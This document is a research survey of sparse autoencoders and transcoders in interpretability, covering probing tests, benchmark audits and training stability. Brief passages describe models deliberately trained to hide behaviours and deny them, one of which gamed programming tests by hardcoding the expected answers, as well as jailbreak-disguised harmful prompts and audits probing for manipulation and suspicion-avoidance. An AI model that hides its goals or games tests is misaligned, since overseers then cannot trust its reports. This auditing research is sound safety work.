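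*A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness* (Olah, 2025) gives a simple example of a transcoder that computes an answer differently from the model it imitates. The model takes a list of numbers and computes the absolute value of each one separately. A transcoder trained on random inputs learns to do the same. But when Olah made one input, (1, 1, 1, 0, 0, …), appear in about 5 percent of the training data, the transcoder learned a latent that fires on that input and produces the whole answer at once, although the model still handles each number separately.

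Training for sparsity favors using one latent for the repeated input because it replaces three. The ordinary latents for the first three numbers also stopped firing on that input, much as a general latent stops firing under absorption.

Memorization causes errors when the input changes slightly. Suppose the memorizing latent's strength is the sum of the first three numbers minus 2, and the latent adds that strength to all three outputs. On (1, 1, 1), it correctly gives (1, 1, 1). On (0.8, 1, 1), it gives (0.8, 0.8, 0.8), but the model returns (0.8, 1, 1).

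As a remedy, Olah proposes comparing the transcoder's Jacobian with the original model's. A Jacobian is a table of how much each output changes when each input changes slightly. In the original model, each output depends only on its own input, whereas the memorizing latent links all three. Penalizing the difference between the two tables removed the latent in this example. Olah presents the work as preliminary and warns that a transcoder for a real model should not match the Jacobian perfectly, because superposition probably adds small, meaningless effects to it.

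Cross-layer transcoders can also misrepresent a model's computation by skipping steps. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits*, a 2026 conference paper, tests this on a hand-built model with two MLPs and two pairs of true-or-false inputs. The first MLP computes whether the inputs in each pair differ, and the second computes whether they differ in both pairs. The trained cross-layer transcoder gave the right outputs for both MLPs without using any second-layer latents. Its first-layer latents detected whole combinations of inputs and produced the final answer directly. Using a separate transcoder for each MLP preserved the two steps.

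Anthropic's penalty encourages this shortcut. A latent that writes a direction of length 1 to one layer has a joined length of 1. If it also writes a direction of length 1 to a second layer, the joined length rises only to √2 (about 1.41), whereas two separate latents would total 2.

The toy model has only 16 possible inputs, so a lookup table is easy to learn. In a full-sized model, such a table could need far too many latents. Some indirect evidence of the same tendency comes from GPT-2 small, where cross-layer transcoders used more than three times as many latents in the first layer as in later ones. Ordinary transcoders, one for each layer but all trained together, used similar numbers in every layer. But nobody knows GPT-2's true circuits, so this comparison cannot show which description is right.

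Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge the problem in their Copenhagen example. With separate transcoders, Copenhagen and Denmark latents reinforced each other over several layers, but the cross-layer version did not show this. They also tested faithfulness by making the same changes to activations in the real model and the corrected replacement. The effects had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 one layer later, but diverged further with each layer after that. Larger dictionaries did slightly worse.

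Shabalin and Piotrowski ran the broadest test in October 2026, on 13 public transcoders for Gemma, Qwen and Llama models. They found that many latents are near copies of single MLP neurons, with similar encoder and decoder directions. These copies are a minority of each dictionary but often account for about half of all latent activity in late layers.

The latents that copy neurons also account for nearly all of the measured faithfulness. In layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B, the transcoder's Jacobian had a cosine similarity of about 0.3 with the real MLP's. The copies alone also reached about 0.3, while the other latents reached only about 0.05. Superposition might explain why the overall similarity is low, but it does not obviously explain why the other latents contribute so little.

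Most of these other latents also depend on the transcoder's random starting values. Shabalin and Piotrowski trained pairs of transcoders that differed only in those values. With 1 million latents, only about 22,000 had a close match in the other run, and nearly half of those were neuron copies. The MLP itself has 20,480 units, counting positive and negative firing separately.

Shabalin and Piotrowski therefore tried using the neurons directly. Ameisen and colleagues had found neurons clearly worse than transcoders, and Shabalin and Piotrowski confirmed this for unmodified neurons. But when they kept only the most active neurons and trained a linear correction for their combined output, the language model's predictions stayed closer to the original than they did with transcoders. The neurons still explained less of the variance than transcoders, which suggests that some of what transcoders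 reconstruct has little effect on the model's behaviour.

Transcoders find some concepts that neurons miss. For each of 1,500 common two-word phrases, Shabalin and Piotrowski picked the latent and the neuron that best detected it, then looked at the text that activated each most strongly. The latent fired on the right phrase in 75.6 percent of cases, and the neuron in almost none. The researchers are unsure whether the model itself uses these phrases as units.

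## Whether the newer designs made sparse autoencoders more useful (2025 to 2026)

The redesigns improved sparse autoencoders on measures of the dictionary itself, such as reconstruction at a given L0 or the rate of absorption. If the early faults kept sparse autoencoders from being useful, dictionaries with fewer faults should also do better on practical tasks. The main tests of this in 2025 used latents as detectors and compared them with ordinary linear probes.

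### Detecting known concepts under difficult conditions

Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, collected 113 data sets, each with a yes-or-no question about a short text, such as whether a headline ran on the front page or whether a name belongs to a basketball player. They ran the texts through Gemma 2 9B and trained ordinary probes on the activation at the last token. For comparison, they passed the same activation through a Gemma Scope autoencoder, picked the 16 or 128 latents whose average strength differed most between the "yes" and "no" examples, and trained a classifier on those latents alone.

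With plenty of good data, the ordinary probe should win, because an imperfect dictionary loses some of the information in the activation. With scarce or poor data, the latents might have an advantage. A probe that weighs thousands of numbers can easily fit accidents in a small sample, whereas one that can use only a few meaningful concepts has less room to go wrong. Kantamneni and colleagues therefore tried four difficult conditions:

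- as few as two training examples
- "yes" examples making up anywhere from 5 to 95 percent of the data
- wrong labels on up to half of the training examples
- test texts that differed from the training texts, for example by being in another language

They scored probes by AUC, the chance that a probe ranks a random "yes" example above a random "no" example. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect probe scores 1. For scarce and unbalanced data, they imitated a researcher who tries several methods and keeps the one that does best on a validation set. The researcher starts with five standard methods, including logistic regression and a small neural network, and then adds the latent-based probes. Suppose logistic regression scores 0.90 on the validation data and 0.89 on the final test, while a latent-based probe scores 0.91 and 0.88. The researcher picks the latent-based probe and scores 0.01 lower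 on the final test than with logistic regression.

With ample, balanced data, this procedure chose latent-based probes on 14 of the 113 data sets, and average performance fell slightly. Adding these probes brought no meaningful improvement with scarce or unbalanced data either. Validation data would be misleading with wrong labels or shifted texts, so Kantamneni and colleagues compared one latent-based probe directly with logistic regression, which did better in both conditions.

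A detector can fail on shifted texts. For example, one latent detected the phrase "living room" almost perfectly in English sentences, but its AUC fell to 0.64 when the researchers translated the sentences into French. The latent did not fire on the French phrase.

Anthropic researchers had reported a small advantage for latents when the classifier used each latent's highest strength anywhere in the text. Kantamneni and colleagues tried this on 60 data sets, and the share on which latents outperformed ordinary probes rose from 2.2 to 19.6 percent. That share fell to 8.7 percent when they also gave the ordinary probes a good way to combine information from several tokens.

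### Eight designs compared

Most of these tests used JumpReLU autoencoders, so Kantamneni and colleagues also compared eight designs. These were the seven designs in the SAEBench benchmark plus a second version of ReLU, all taken from the SAEBench collection as dictionaries of about 16,000 latents for Gemma 2 2B. For each design, they averaged the AUC over all the data sets and kept the result from its best L0. Newer designs scored slightly higher, but the trend was not statistically significant. Results were similar under the more difficult conditions.

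In *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, a blog post about the study, Kantamneni and Engels conclude that reconstruction may be a poor guide to performance on practical tasks. They add that newer designs do not consistently perform better on most SAEBench tasks either. Matryoshka is a partial exception, since it scored highest on SAEBench's own probing test on Gemma 2 2B.

Differences between the two probing tests may explain this. SAEBench scores single latents, so a gap in a latent lowers the score directly. A classifier with 16 latents can work around some gaps, for example by adding the "short" latent if the latent for words beginning with S misses "short". Choosing the best L0 for each design also means the designs may be compared at different sparsities. This is reasonable for a practical test, since users can choose their L0, but it lets an older design compensate for its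 faults by activating more latents. In the main experiments on Gemma 2 9B, a higher L0 improved probing, while dictionary width hardly mattered.

The comparison is therefore good evidence that better reconstruction does not improve probing much. It is weaker evidence that reducing absorption does not help. Reducing absorption should matter most to someone who relies on a single latent.

### Harmful requests in unfamiliar disguises

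In their March 2025 update, Smith and colleagues at Google DeepMind turned to a task closer to safety work. They tried to detect harmful requests from users, even when the prompt included a jailbreak, which is text designed to get around a model's refusals. They also disguised harmless prompts as harmful ones, for example by asking how many words a dangerous request contained. The final test used different collections of prompts, with jailbreaks and disguises absent from the training data.

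A linear probe on the chat version of Gemma 2 9B scored an AUC of 1.0 on familiar kinds of prompt and 0.999 on unfamiliar ones. The best single sparse autoencoder latent could not fit the training data. About 20 latents together could, and they worked on new prompts of the same kind, but they did distinctly worse than the linear probe on unfamiliar kinds. The team had expected the latents to do better there, because a few meaningful latents should have been less likely to pick up misleading patterns. Training the autoencoders further on chat data closed only about half of the gap.

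Smith and colleagues suggest several explanations. The dictionary may lack some of the necessary directions, or its latents may represent the concepts badly. Misleading patterns may also have their own latents, in which case using few latents does not protect against them. Or "harmful intent" may not be a simple combination of the model's features, so even a perfect dictionary would need many latents to describe it. A better design could add missing directions or improve bad latents, but it could not fix a mismatch between the task and the model's own concepts.

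The team announced that it would give fundamental research on sparse autoencoders lower priority, at least for now. It also cited other groups' negative results on probing, steering and unlearning, and faults such as absorption, weak firings without clear meaning, and latents that fail to fire on text that fits their description. It doubted that researchers could fix all of these faults, and speculated that the field had invested too much in the method.

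Smith and colleagues said they would still use sparse autoencoders as one of their tools, and that it was extremely hard to tell fundamental faults from fixable ones. They advised researchers to spend less effort on the trade-off between sparsity and reconstruction and more on specific faults. They gave Matryoshka training as an encouraging example, and Google DeepMind later adopted it for Gemma Scope 2.

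### Whether probing is a fair test

Sam Marks, a researcher at Anthropic, objected in an exchange he copied into the post's comments. He argued that the experiments tested whether classifiers generalize better when they depend on only a few understandable concepts. They might not, even if a sparse autoencoder had split the activations perfectly, so he thought the result counted more against interpretability in general than against sparse autoencoders. A reader of the *Takeaways* post similarly argued that some tasks, such as judging whether one sentence follows from another, may depend on many features at once. A probe limited to a few latents would then do worse even with an ideal dictionary.

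Neel Nanda, who co-wrote the update, replied that the team had based its decision on many results, not just this experiment. He also thought that a slightly worse score would have been acceptable, but that a large gap suggested the latents did not match the right concepts.

Some of the evidence supports Nanda. Smith and colleagues also trained a linear probe on the autoencoder's whole reconstruction. Compared with a probe on the original activations, its AUC was only 0.002 lower on familiar prompts but 0.048 lower on unfamiliar ones. This probe was not limited to a few latents, so the autoencoder must have discarded useful information. Further training on chat data reduced that loss only from 0.048 to 0.039.

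The rest of the gap is still hard to interpret because of Marks's objection. The objection also limits what we can conclude from the comparison of eight designs. If an ideal dictionary would not win at sparse probing, a better dictionary might not improve the results much.

Marks thinks a fairer test is to have a person read the latents' labels and decide which ones a classifier should ignore. This could help when nobody has labelled data that separates the unwanted concept from the wanted one. SAEBench's test with professors and nurses is based on such a task, and Matryoshka did best there on Gemma 2 2B. But Marks acknowledges that deleting gendered words from the text also works well on that task. So the design affects the results there, but the task does not show that anyone needs a sparse autoencoder for it.

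### Discovering concepts nobody has named

Peng, Movva and colleagues defend sparse autoencoders on different grounds in *Position: Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns* (2025). In probing and steering, the researcher names a concept in advance, and many methods work well for that. In discovery, the researcher wants to learn which concept matters, such as which property of a headline attracts readers. A sparse autoencoder's dictionary supplies thousands of candidate concepts, and the researcher can select those that predict the outcome.

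Discovery also tolerates faulty latents better than detection does. A latent for surprise that misses a third of surprising headlines may still lead a researcher to the idea that surprise attracts readers. The researcher can then have a language model label every headline for surprise and test the idea without using the latent again. Peng and colleagues point out that this check can catch an unreliable latent, whereas in detection the latent's errors directly affect the result. If they are right, reducing absorption should help discovery less than detection. Missing concepts would matter more, because a dictionary with no latent for a concept cannot lead a researcher to it.

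Both 2025 probing projects include discoveries made with latents. Smith and colleagues noticed that a latent for question marks separated their harmless prompts from their harmful ones, because only the harmless set contained questions. They corrected the data, which probably helped the linear probe too. Kantamneni and colleagues found a latent for ungrammatical text that often didn't match the labels in a well-known grammar data set. They then had three language models classify 1,000 of the sentences, and the majority answer differed from the label for about a quarter of them.

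The ordinary probe had also found mislabelled sentences, so the latent was not essential. In their blog post, Kantamneni and Engels say the work was considerably easier with latents because existing websites already describe them. They also expect an ordinary probe to miss a misleading pattern that is only the second or third most important in the data.

Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2025) ran a larger test of discovery in *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*. They passed texts through Llama 3.3 70B and recorded which of about 65,000 latents fired on each. They then looked for possible differences between two collections of texts by finding latents that fired more often on one than the other. When they compared answers from ten AI models, the results suggested that Grok 4 clarifies ambiguous questions more often than the others, and a language model used as a judge confirmed a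 difference of 20 percentage points. The method found larger differences than asking a language model to compare the texts, at between an eighth and a half of the cost.

Sparse autoencoders' advantage in quality shrank when the competing method improved. In *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing*, Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026) had a language model list the differences between pairs of answers, then grouped and summarized them. Over three comparisons, these descriptions were about as accurate and interesting as those from a sparse autoencoder, and usually more general. For two versions of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, the language model method identified greater use of tables in one version, while the autoencoder method identified more pipe and hyphen characters, which form tables in raw text.

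Neither method found that a modified Gemma model assumed its user was female, because the assumption rarely appeared in the model's answers. Kempf and colleagues think that access to the model's activations might have revealed it. It is therefore reasonable to defend sparse autoencoders as tools for discovery, but there is limited evidence that they have a unique advantage. Their lower cost is a better-supported benefit, especially when researchers reuse the same latents for many comparisons.

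### Sparse autoencoders in model audits

Audits combine discovery and detection, since investigators look for bad behaviour without knowing what form it takes. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 models, each to have one of 14 hidden behaviours and to avoid admitting it. An AI agent questioned each model and submitted ten guesses about its behaviour. With ordinary chat alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5 percent of runs. The best tool, which had another language model write many varied openings for the audited model to continue, raised this to 58 percent. Sparse autoencoders gave little benefit on any type of model.

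They did help in one case, where a model had a hidden bias against AI regulation. The agent ran each test 16 times.

| Tool added to ordinary chat | Runs that found the bias |
|---|---|
| None | 1 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 8 |
| Activation oracle, a language model trained to answer questions about activations | 14 |
| Varied text for the target to continue | 15 |

Latents for AI governance and criticism of government led the agent to ask about regulation. In another case, the model cheated on impossible programming tasks by writing the expected test answers into its code. Relevant latents fired for the format of programming contests, but the agent did not use them and asked only general questions about puzzles and code. A dictionary with fewer faults would probably not have helped there.

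Sheshadri and colleagues tested only one set of autoencoders, made by the company Goodfire for Llama 3.3 70B. Jiang and colleagues used the same set, so neither study can show whether a different design would have changed the results.

Anthropic has continued to use latents to audit its own models. Its system card for Claude Opus 4.6 lists them among several experimental tools for investigating the model's behaviour, along with attribution graphs and activation oracles. *White-Box Interpretability*, an outside summary of the company's later audit of Claude Mythos Preview, describes an autoencoder trained on a layer about two-thirds of the way through the model. Its latents included ones labelled "strategic manipulation" and "avoiding suspicion". The auditors estimated which latents influenced the model's output, so they did not have to rely on labels alone.

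Other groups use latents to intervene in a model. *BLOCK-EM* (2026) aims to prevent emergent misalignment, in which training a model on a narrow kind of bad behaviour makes it behave badly more widely. The method blocks selected latents and does not directly use the autoencoder's reconstruction, so better reconstruction would not directly help it, although cleaner latent directions might.

Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) presents a method that uses no dictionary. One language model describes an activation in words, and another tries to rebuild the activation from the description. Anthropic developed the method because the outputs of sparse autoencoders and attribution graphs are still hard to interpret. A written description can mention both a general concept and a special case, so it need not leave gaps like the one in the "short" example. But training still rewards reconstruction,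 and a description could help rebuild an activation without accurately describing what the model represents.

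## Tests against known answers, random baselines and noisy metrics (2026)

Sparse autoencoders with better benchmark scores were little more useful in practice, which raises the question of what the scores measure. Nobody knows the true features of a language model, so benchmarks can only measure signs of a good dictionary, such as latents that are easy to describe. In 2026, several researchers tested whether these signs are reliable, using artificial data with known features, dictionaries with random parts, and repeated runs of the same benchmark.

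### Artificial data with independent features

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) gave 3,200 features random directions in a 100-dimensional space. Each activation was a sum of about 20 features, which occurred independently. The dictionaries had 3,200 latents and an L0 of 20, so a perfect dictionary was possible. A feature counted as recovered if at least one latent's direction had a cosine similarity above 0.8 with it.

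In one version of the data, all features were equally common. In a more realistic version, the rarest occurred about once in 300,000 activations and the most common about once in 16.

| Design | Recovered, equal frequencies | Recovered, varied frequencies |
|---|---|---|
| TopK | 99.9% | 43% |
| BatchTopK | 3 of 3,200 features | 7–9% |
| JumpReLU | Almost none | 7–9% |
| Matryoshka | 0.03% | 7–9% |

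Shi and colleagues report 0.03 percent for Matryoshka, or a single feature. These failures did not show up in reconstruction. With equal frequencies, the three designs that recovered almost nothing still explained about 67 percent of the variance. With varied frequencies, all four designs explained 71 percent, and almost all the features they recovered were among the most common. Matryoshka recovered a few more medium-frequency features but missed some of the most common ones.

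Korznikov and colleagues think TopK did better because its strict limit on active latents allows fewer alternative solutions during training. TopK had no comparable advantage in their tests on real activations, so they do not conclude that it is the best design in general.

### Artificial data with related features

Features in a language model are unlikely to be independent, so Chanin and Garriga-Alonso included relations between features in their benchmark, SynthSAEBench. It has 16,384 features in 768 dimensions, and 10,880 of these form 128 trees. A child feature can occur only with its parent, and two children of the same parent never occur together. The whole set also has weaker correlations, and some features are far more common than others.

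The dictionaries have only 4,096 latents, fewer than the number of features, because the same is probably true of dictionaries for real models. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained five designs at L0 levels from 15 to 45, with five runs at each level. They matched latents to features one to one and averaged the cosine similarities of the pairs. They also measured how accurately each latent fired when its closest feature was present.

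Matryoshka did best on both measures, despite reconstructing activations poorly. JumpReLU and BatchTopK came next and were nearly equal. Matching pursuit, a design that chooses latents one at a time, reconstructed activations best but matched the features badly. It explained more variance when the features overlapped more, which suggests it was using accidental overlaps to reduce the error. In a version with deeper trees, the L1 design did poorly on everything. But it matched the features' directions best when their strengths varied a lot, a result Chanin and Garriga-Alonso could not explain.

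Even Matryoshka reached an F1 score of only about 0.88 for firing at the right times, while linear probes averaged 0.97 on the 4,096 most common features. Every feature in this data is a straight direction, so curved features cannot explain the gap. The narrow width may account for part of it, because it makes latents more likely to mix features.

### Why the rankings disagree

Matryoshka came last on one kind of artificial data and first on the other. The two data sets differ in several ways:

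| | Korznikov and colleagues | SynthSAEBench |
|---|---|---|
| Features | 3,200 | 16,384 |
| Dimensions | 100 | 768 |
| Latents | 3,200 | 4,096 |
| Features present on average | 20 | 34 |
| Relations between features | None | Trees and correlations |
| Plain TopK in the designers' main test | Yes | No |

Matryoshka training assumes that some features are more general than others. When all features are independent and equally common, the first latents have no general features to learn. They still have to reconstruct whole activations without the later latents, which pushes them to mix unrelated features. SynthSAEBench, by contrast, has the kind of hierarchy the method is meant to capture.

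Overlap also makes the smaller data set very hard. When an encoder looks for one feature, the others that are present add interference. For random directions and features of similar strength, its typical size relative to the feature is:

```
interference  ≈  √( features present / dimensions )

Korznikov and colleagues:    √(20 / 100)  ≈  0.45
SynthSAEBench:               √(34 / 768)  ≈  0.21
```

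At 0.45, roughly 40 of the 3,180 absent features would look at least as strong as a typical feature that is present, so a single-step encoder could not reliably choose the right 20, even with perfect directions. At 0.21, such mistakes would be very rare.

These differences do not fully explain the disagreement, because Korznikov and colleagues also trained their four designs on SynthSAEBench and again found TopK best and Matryoshka worst. With 100 active latents, the average similarity between true and learned features was 0.83 for TopK, 0.50 for JumpReLU, 0.49 for BatchTopK and 0.38 for Matryoshka. Chanin later trained dictionaries of five designs, including Matryoshka, on the same data, and they scored 0.56 to 0.79 on a similar measure.

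Differences in training settings are a likely cause. Korznikov and colleagues kept the settings from their first experiment, whereas Chanin and Garriga-Alonso adjusted JumpReLU for this data and gave Matryoshka an improved auxiliary loss to reduce dead latents. The large gap between TopK and BatchTopK also suggests a training problem, since BatchTopK reconstructed activations slightly better than TopK in SAEBench. The tests on artificial data therefore show that Matryoshka can recover hierarchical features well when researchers tune its training, but they don't show that it recovers features better in general.

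### Dictionaries with random parts

Artificial data may not resemble a language model's activations, so Korznikov and colleagues also tested dictionaries on real activations, mainly from layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. They compared fully trained dictionaries with three restricted versions. The first had a frozen decoder, so its latents kept their random directions. The second had a nearly frozen decoder, in which each direction had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point. The third had a frozen encoder, so random directions determined which inputs could activate each latent.

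If a score shows that a dictionary has learned real features, it should be much higher for trained dictionaries than for random baselines. On automated interpretability, however, the trained dictionaries scored 0.90 and the random baselines 0.87. The table shows the other scores for BatchTopK dictionaries with 73,728 latents and an L0 of 160.

| Measure | Fully trained | Frozen decoder | Nearly frozen decoder | Frozen encoder |
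|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variance explained | 0.85 | 0.57 | 0.79 | 0.48 |
| Probing with one latent | 0.72 | 0.69 | 0.66 | 0.64 |
| Probing with five latents | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Causal editing (RAVEL) | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.73 | 0.64 |

The paper's headline comparison uses the best baseline for each measure. On single-latent probing, the best baseline scored 0.69 and the trained dictionary scored 0.72. On causal editing, a different baseline scored 0.73 and the trained dictionary scored 0.72. No single baseline matches the trained dictionary on every measure. Across all the layers, models and designs in the main comparison, the trained dictionary was significantly better in 21 of 30 probing comparisons and 20 of 30 editing comparisons.

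The limit on the baselines also left them a lot of room to learn. A direction with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its starting point can have a similarity of 0.6 to a feature at right angles to that point, because 0.8² + 0.6² = 1. In 2,304 dimensions, almost any feature is nearly at right angles to a random starting point. But tightening the limit from 0.8 to 0.95, which reduces the possible similarity from 0.6 to about 0.31, lowered the probing score only from 0.66 to 0.64 and the editing score from 0.73 to 0.68. So limited learning of directions was enough for fairly good scores.

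The encoder still trained normally when the decoder was frozen or nearly frozen. This matters because some benchmarks depend only on when latents fire. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) showed this by shuffling the decoder directions of a trained dictionary, so that each latent wrote the wrong direction. Probing and automated interpretability scores stayed the same, while the RAVEL score fell from 0.70 to 0.29. A random decoder is therefore not a proper baseline for probing or automated interpretability.

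Chanin also tested a dictionary whose weights were all random, with its threshold set to give the same L0 as the trained one. On probing with five latents, the random dictionary scored 0.74 and the trained one 0.86. On automated interpretability, they scored 0.69 and 0.79. Training improved both scores, but a dictionary can score fairly well on these tests without having learned anything.

Circuit-level tests separate trained and random directions more clearly. Shi and colleagues cite an experiment by Makelov and colleagues on GPT-2 small, which used sentences such as the one about Mary and John. The experimenters tried to make the model behave as if it had read a different sentence by changing a few latents. A dictionary with a frozen random decoder did much worse than trained dictionaries. This is good evidence that training finds directions the model uses, at least for one well-studied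 task. Korznikov and colleagues likewise present their results as a criticism of the usual tests, not of sparse autoencoders in general.

### An audit of SAEBench

Chanin, who had worked on SAEBench, examined six of its measures. They included a newer probing test based on the 113 data sets of Kantamneni and colleagues. To find out how much chance affects the scores, he ran every test five times on the same Gemma Scope dictionary. When two dictionaries have one score each, the difference has to exceed a minimum before it is reliable at the 95 percent level:

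```
minimum difference  ≈  3.93 × standard deviation of repeated scores
```

| Test | Average score | Minimum difference |
|---|---|---|
| Probing with one latent, 113 data sets | 0.763 | 0.004 |
| Probing with one latent, original 5 data sets | 0.722 | 0.035 |
| Automated interpretability | 0.839 | 0.016 |
| RAVEL, combined score | 0.706 | 0.004 |
| Spurious correlation removal, 10 latents | 0.174 | 0.031 |
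| Targeted probe perturbation, 50 latents | 0.094 | 0.083 |

For targeted probe perturbation, the minimum difference is almost as large as the score itself. These figures include only the randomness in the test, and retraining the dictionary adds more.

Spurious correlation removal and targeted probe perturbation had more serious problems than noise. When the tests turned off 500 latents, both scores fell as training continued, as if training made the dictionaries worse. With 10 latents, the usual setting, the spurious correlation removal score still fell during training for two of four dictionaries.

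Chanin then used SynthSAEBench to check the scores against known features. Targeted probe perturbation scores with 10 latents had almost no correlation with how well a dictionary's directions matched the features. For spurious correlation removal, the correlation was 0.65 with 10 latents but −0.64 with 500. Even with 10, the test ranked a dictionary with 4,096 exactly correct latents below 11 of 35 trained dictionaries. The correlation also ranged from 0.90 to −0.10 under reasonable changes to the artificial data. Chanin recommends that researchers stop using both tests.

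Probing passed this check, although it distinguishes poorly between good dictionaries. With 16 latents, almost every trained dictionary detected single features with more than 99 percent accuracy, even though the dictionaries' average similarity to the true features ranged from 0.56 to 0.79.

### What the audit means for Matryoshka

Matryoshka had led SAEBench on absorption, RAVEL, single-concept probing and both of the tests that Chanin rejects. Its results on the two rejected tests are now weak evidence, including its result on ignoring gender when telling professors from nurses, which had seemed to show a practical benefit. Rejecting these tests also weakens part of the evidence for giving the inner dictionaries less weight. Spurious correlation removal had puzzlingly favoured giving them more weight, but that may be due more to the test than to the dictionaries.

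The RAVEL score is highly repeatable, but a nearly frozen decoder can score as well as a trained one, and nobody can check the score against known features in artificial data. The probing result is better supported, if the difference is larger than the noise.

Comparisons between similar dictionaries are much less reliable. Chanin trained four variants of Matryoshka three times each and compared them on 34 measures. Only seven measures could distinguish differences between the variants from chance, and four of those measured reconstruction. On several others, a different variant scored best in each of the three training runs. If a paper reports a small improvement on one of these measures after training each variant only once, the improvement may be due to chance.

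Chanin's check against known features uses artificial data that he helped design, and Matryoshka does well on that data. But the falling scores during training come from real activations and do not depend on the artificial data.

### Checks on the absorption score

The audit left out the absorption score because that score measures one specific fault rather than overall quality. The main evidence for Matryoshka therefore comes from a measure that the audit did not test, and other work shows that this measure has some limits.

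A dictionary can score low on absorption because it has no latent for the concept at all. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026) applied the first-letter test to ReLU and TopK dictionaries and found at most 7.8 percent absorption in the ReLU ones. But at an L0 below about 50, the ReLU dictionaries' letter latents fired on only 9 to 70 percent of the words they should have covered, and no other latent covered the rest. Absorption was low because these dictionaries barely represented the letters. Poor representation is less likely to explain Matryoshka's low absorption scores, since Matryoshka also did well when a single latent had to detect a concept.

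A metric can also make the opposite error and miss absorption that weakens a general latent without silencing it. SAEBench's version of the first-letter test counts this partial absorption, which Chanin and colleagues had described, but the original test does not. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies?* (2026) reports a similar "soft" absorption in autoencoders designed to capture hierarchies. It also found that the hierarchies were meaningful but mostly shallow, and that absorption remained a central problem.

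Few tests have checked whether the two versions agree outside spelling. In a personal blog post, *Does the standard SAE feature-absorption metric over-report?*, Jakub Dvořák tried both on whether a word is capitalized. SAEBench's version reported absorption on 12 percent of 130 tokens, compared with 3 percent for a random direction. The original test, which checks whether the model depends on the other latent, found none on 727 tokens in Gemma 2 2B or 273 in Gemma 2 9B. SAEBench's result may reflect a concept spread over several latents rather than absorbed by one.

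This result deserves little weight by itself, because it concerns one property and one family of autoencoders, and the 12 percent is only slightly above the random baseline. Dvořák also found that absorption followed much the same pattern for last letters as for first letters, becoming more common as L0 fell. The effect is therefore not limited to first letters, although last letters still only test spelling. *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) extends SAEBench's kind of measure to families of concepts, which is a more useful direction for testing claims about meaning.

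Repeated training runs by Jin and colleagues showed that the advantage of Matryoshka autoencoders on first letters is too large to dismiss as noise. It is unclear how far that result extends beyond spelling.

### Training at the wrong L0

In *Sparse but Wrong* (2025), Chanin and Garriga-Alonso argue that L0 has a right range and that many autoencoders are trained outside it. Researchers usually treat L0 as a matter of preference, with low values giving simpler descriptions and high values giving better reconstructions. Shi and colleagues summarize the paper as finding that latents mix correlated features when L0 is too low, and can mix features in other faulty ways when it is too high.

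A small example shows why a low L0 causes mixing. Suppose that features A and B have the directions (1, 0) and (0, 1), and each has a strength of 1 when present. Each occurs alone on 20 percent of tokens, and they occur together on 30 percent. The dictionary has two latents, but only one may fire on a token. If the latents match the features, each token with both features has an error of 1. Tilting each latent towards the other feature reduces the total:

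```
                                 one feature       both features
correct, (1, 0) and (0, 1):      0.40 × 0      +   0.30 × 1       =   0.30
tilted, (0.88, 0.47)
    and (0.47, 0.88):            0.40 × 0.22   +   0.30 × 0.17    ≈   0.14
```

The wrong dictionary has less than half the error of the correct one. If two latents could fire at once, the correct dictionary would reconstruct every token perfectly. The tilted latents have a cosine similarity of 0.83, compared with 0 for the correct ones. Mixing can therefore make decoder directions too similar, which is a clue that the L0 is wrong.

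This differs from the hedging that narrow dictionaries cause, because the example has a latent for every feature. The limit on how many latents can fire is enough to distort them. Changing the activation function does not fix this. TopK, BatchTopK and JumpReLU all let researchers control L0, but none of them automatically sets L0 to the right value.

Even with known features, it is hard to say which L0 is best. In Chanin's tests on SynthSAEBench, latents fired less accurately as L0 rose from 15 to 45 in four of five designs, while in Matryoshka accuracy peaked at an L0 of about 25 to 30. The match between learned and true directions stayed level or improved slightly over the same range. A higher L0 made latents miss fewer cases but fire wrongly more often, as Chanin and colleagues had seen with first letters. On average, 34 features were present, but the dictionaries were too narrow to hold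 every feature, which may be why firing was most accurate at a lower L0.

Some splitting may also come from a poor choice of L0. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) tests dictionaries of 512 to 131,000 latents on word beginnings, such as words starting with "a" and the narrower groups starting with "ab" or "ac". Splitting appeared at intermediate widths but disappeared when the narrower dictionaries had the same sparsity setting as the widest. The paper suggests that too tight a limit on active latents may be the main cause.

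Comparing designs at the same L0 prevents one from winning just by using more active latents, but that L0 may be wrong for all of them or suit one better than another. Matryoshka's advantages in SAEBench mostly disappeared above an L0 of 200, so some of the faults it corrects may be caused by a low L0.

### Different latents from different runs

Because training starts from random values, two runs on the same activations can end with different dictionaries. Gonçalo Paulo and Nora Belrose reported in 2025 that only about 30 percent of features were shared between such runs. Jedryszek and Crook (2026), in *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization*, applied a stricter test to TopK dictionaries of 16,384 latents for Pythia-70M. They counted a latent as shared only if its encoder row and decoder direction both matched those of the same latent in the other run, with cosine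 similarities above 0.7. Fewer than 2 percent of live latents were shared across three runs.

The proportion of latents with counterparts in another dictionary depends heavily on the dictionaries and the test. Leask and colleagues found counterparts for nearly all latents in two GPT-2 dictionaries of equal width, but they did not require the encoders to match. A wide dictionary can also divide the same activations in more ways.

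Jedryszek and Crook made their dictionaries more consistent by penalizing the squared size of the weights, which raised the proportion of shared latents from 2 percent to about 35 percent. However, with 40 active latents per token, the penalty left only 1,699 of the 16,384 latents alive. The number of shared latents therefore rose much less than the proportion did, from about 330 (2 percent of 16,384) to about 600 (35 percent of 1,699). Jedryszek and Crook suspect that training a smaller dictionary would have had a similar effect, but they did not test this.

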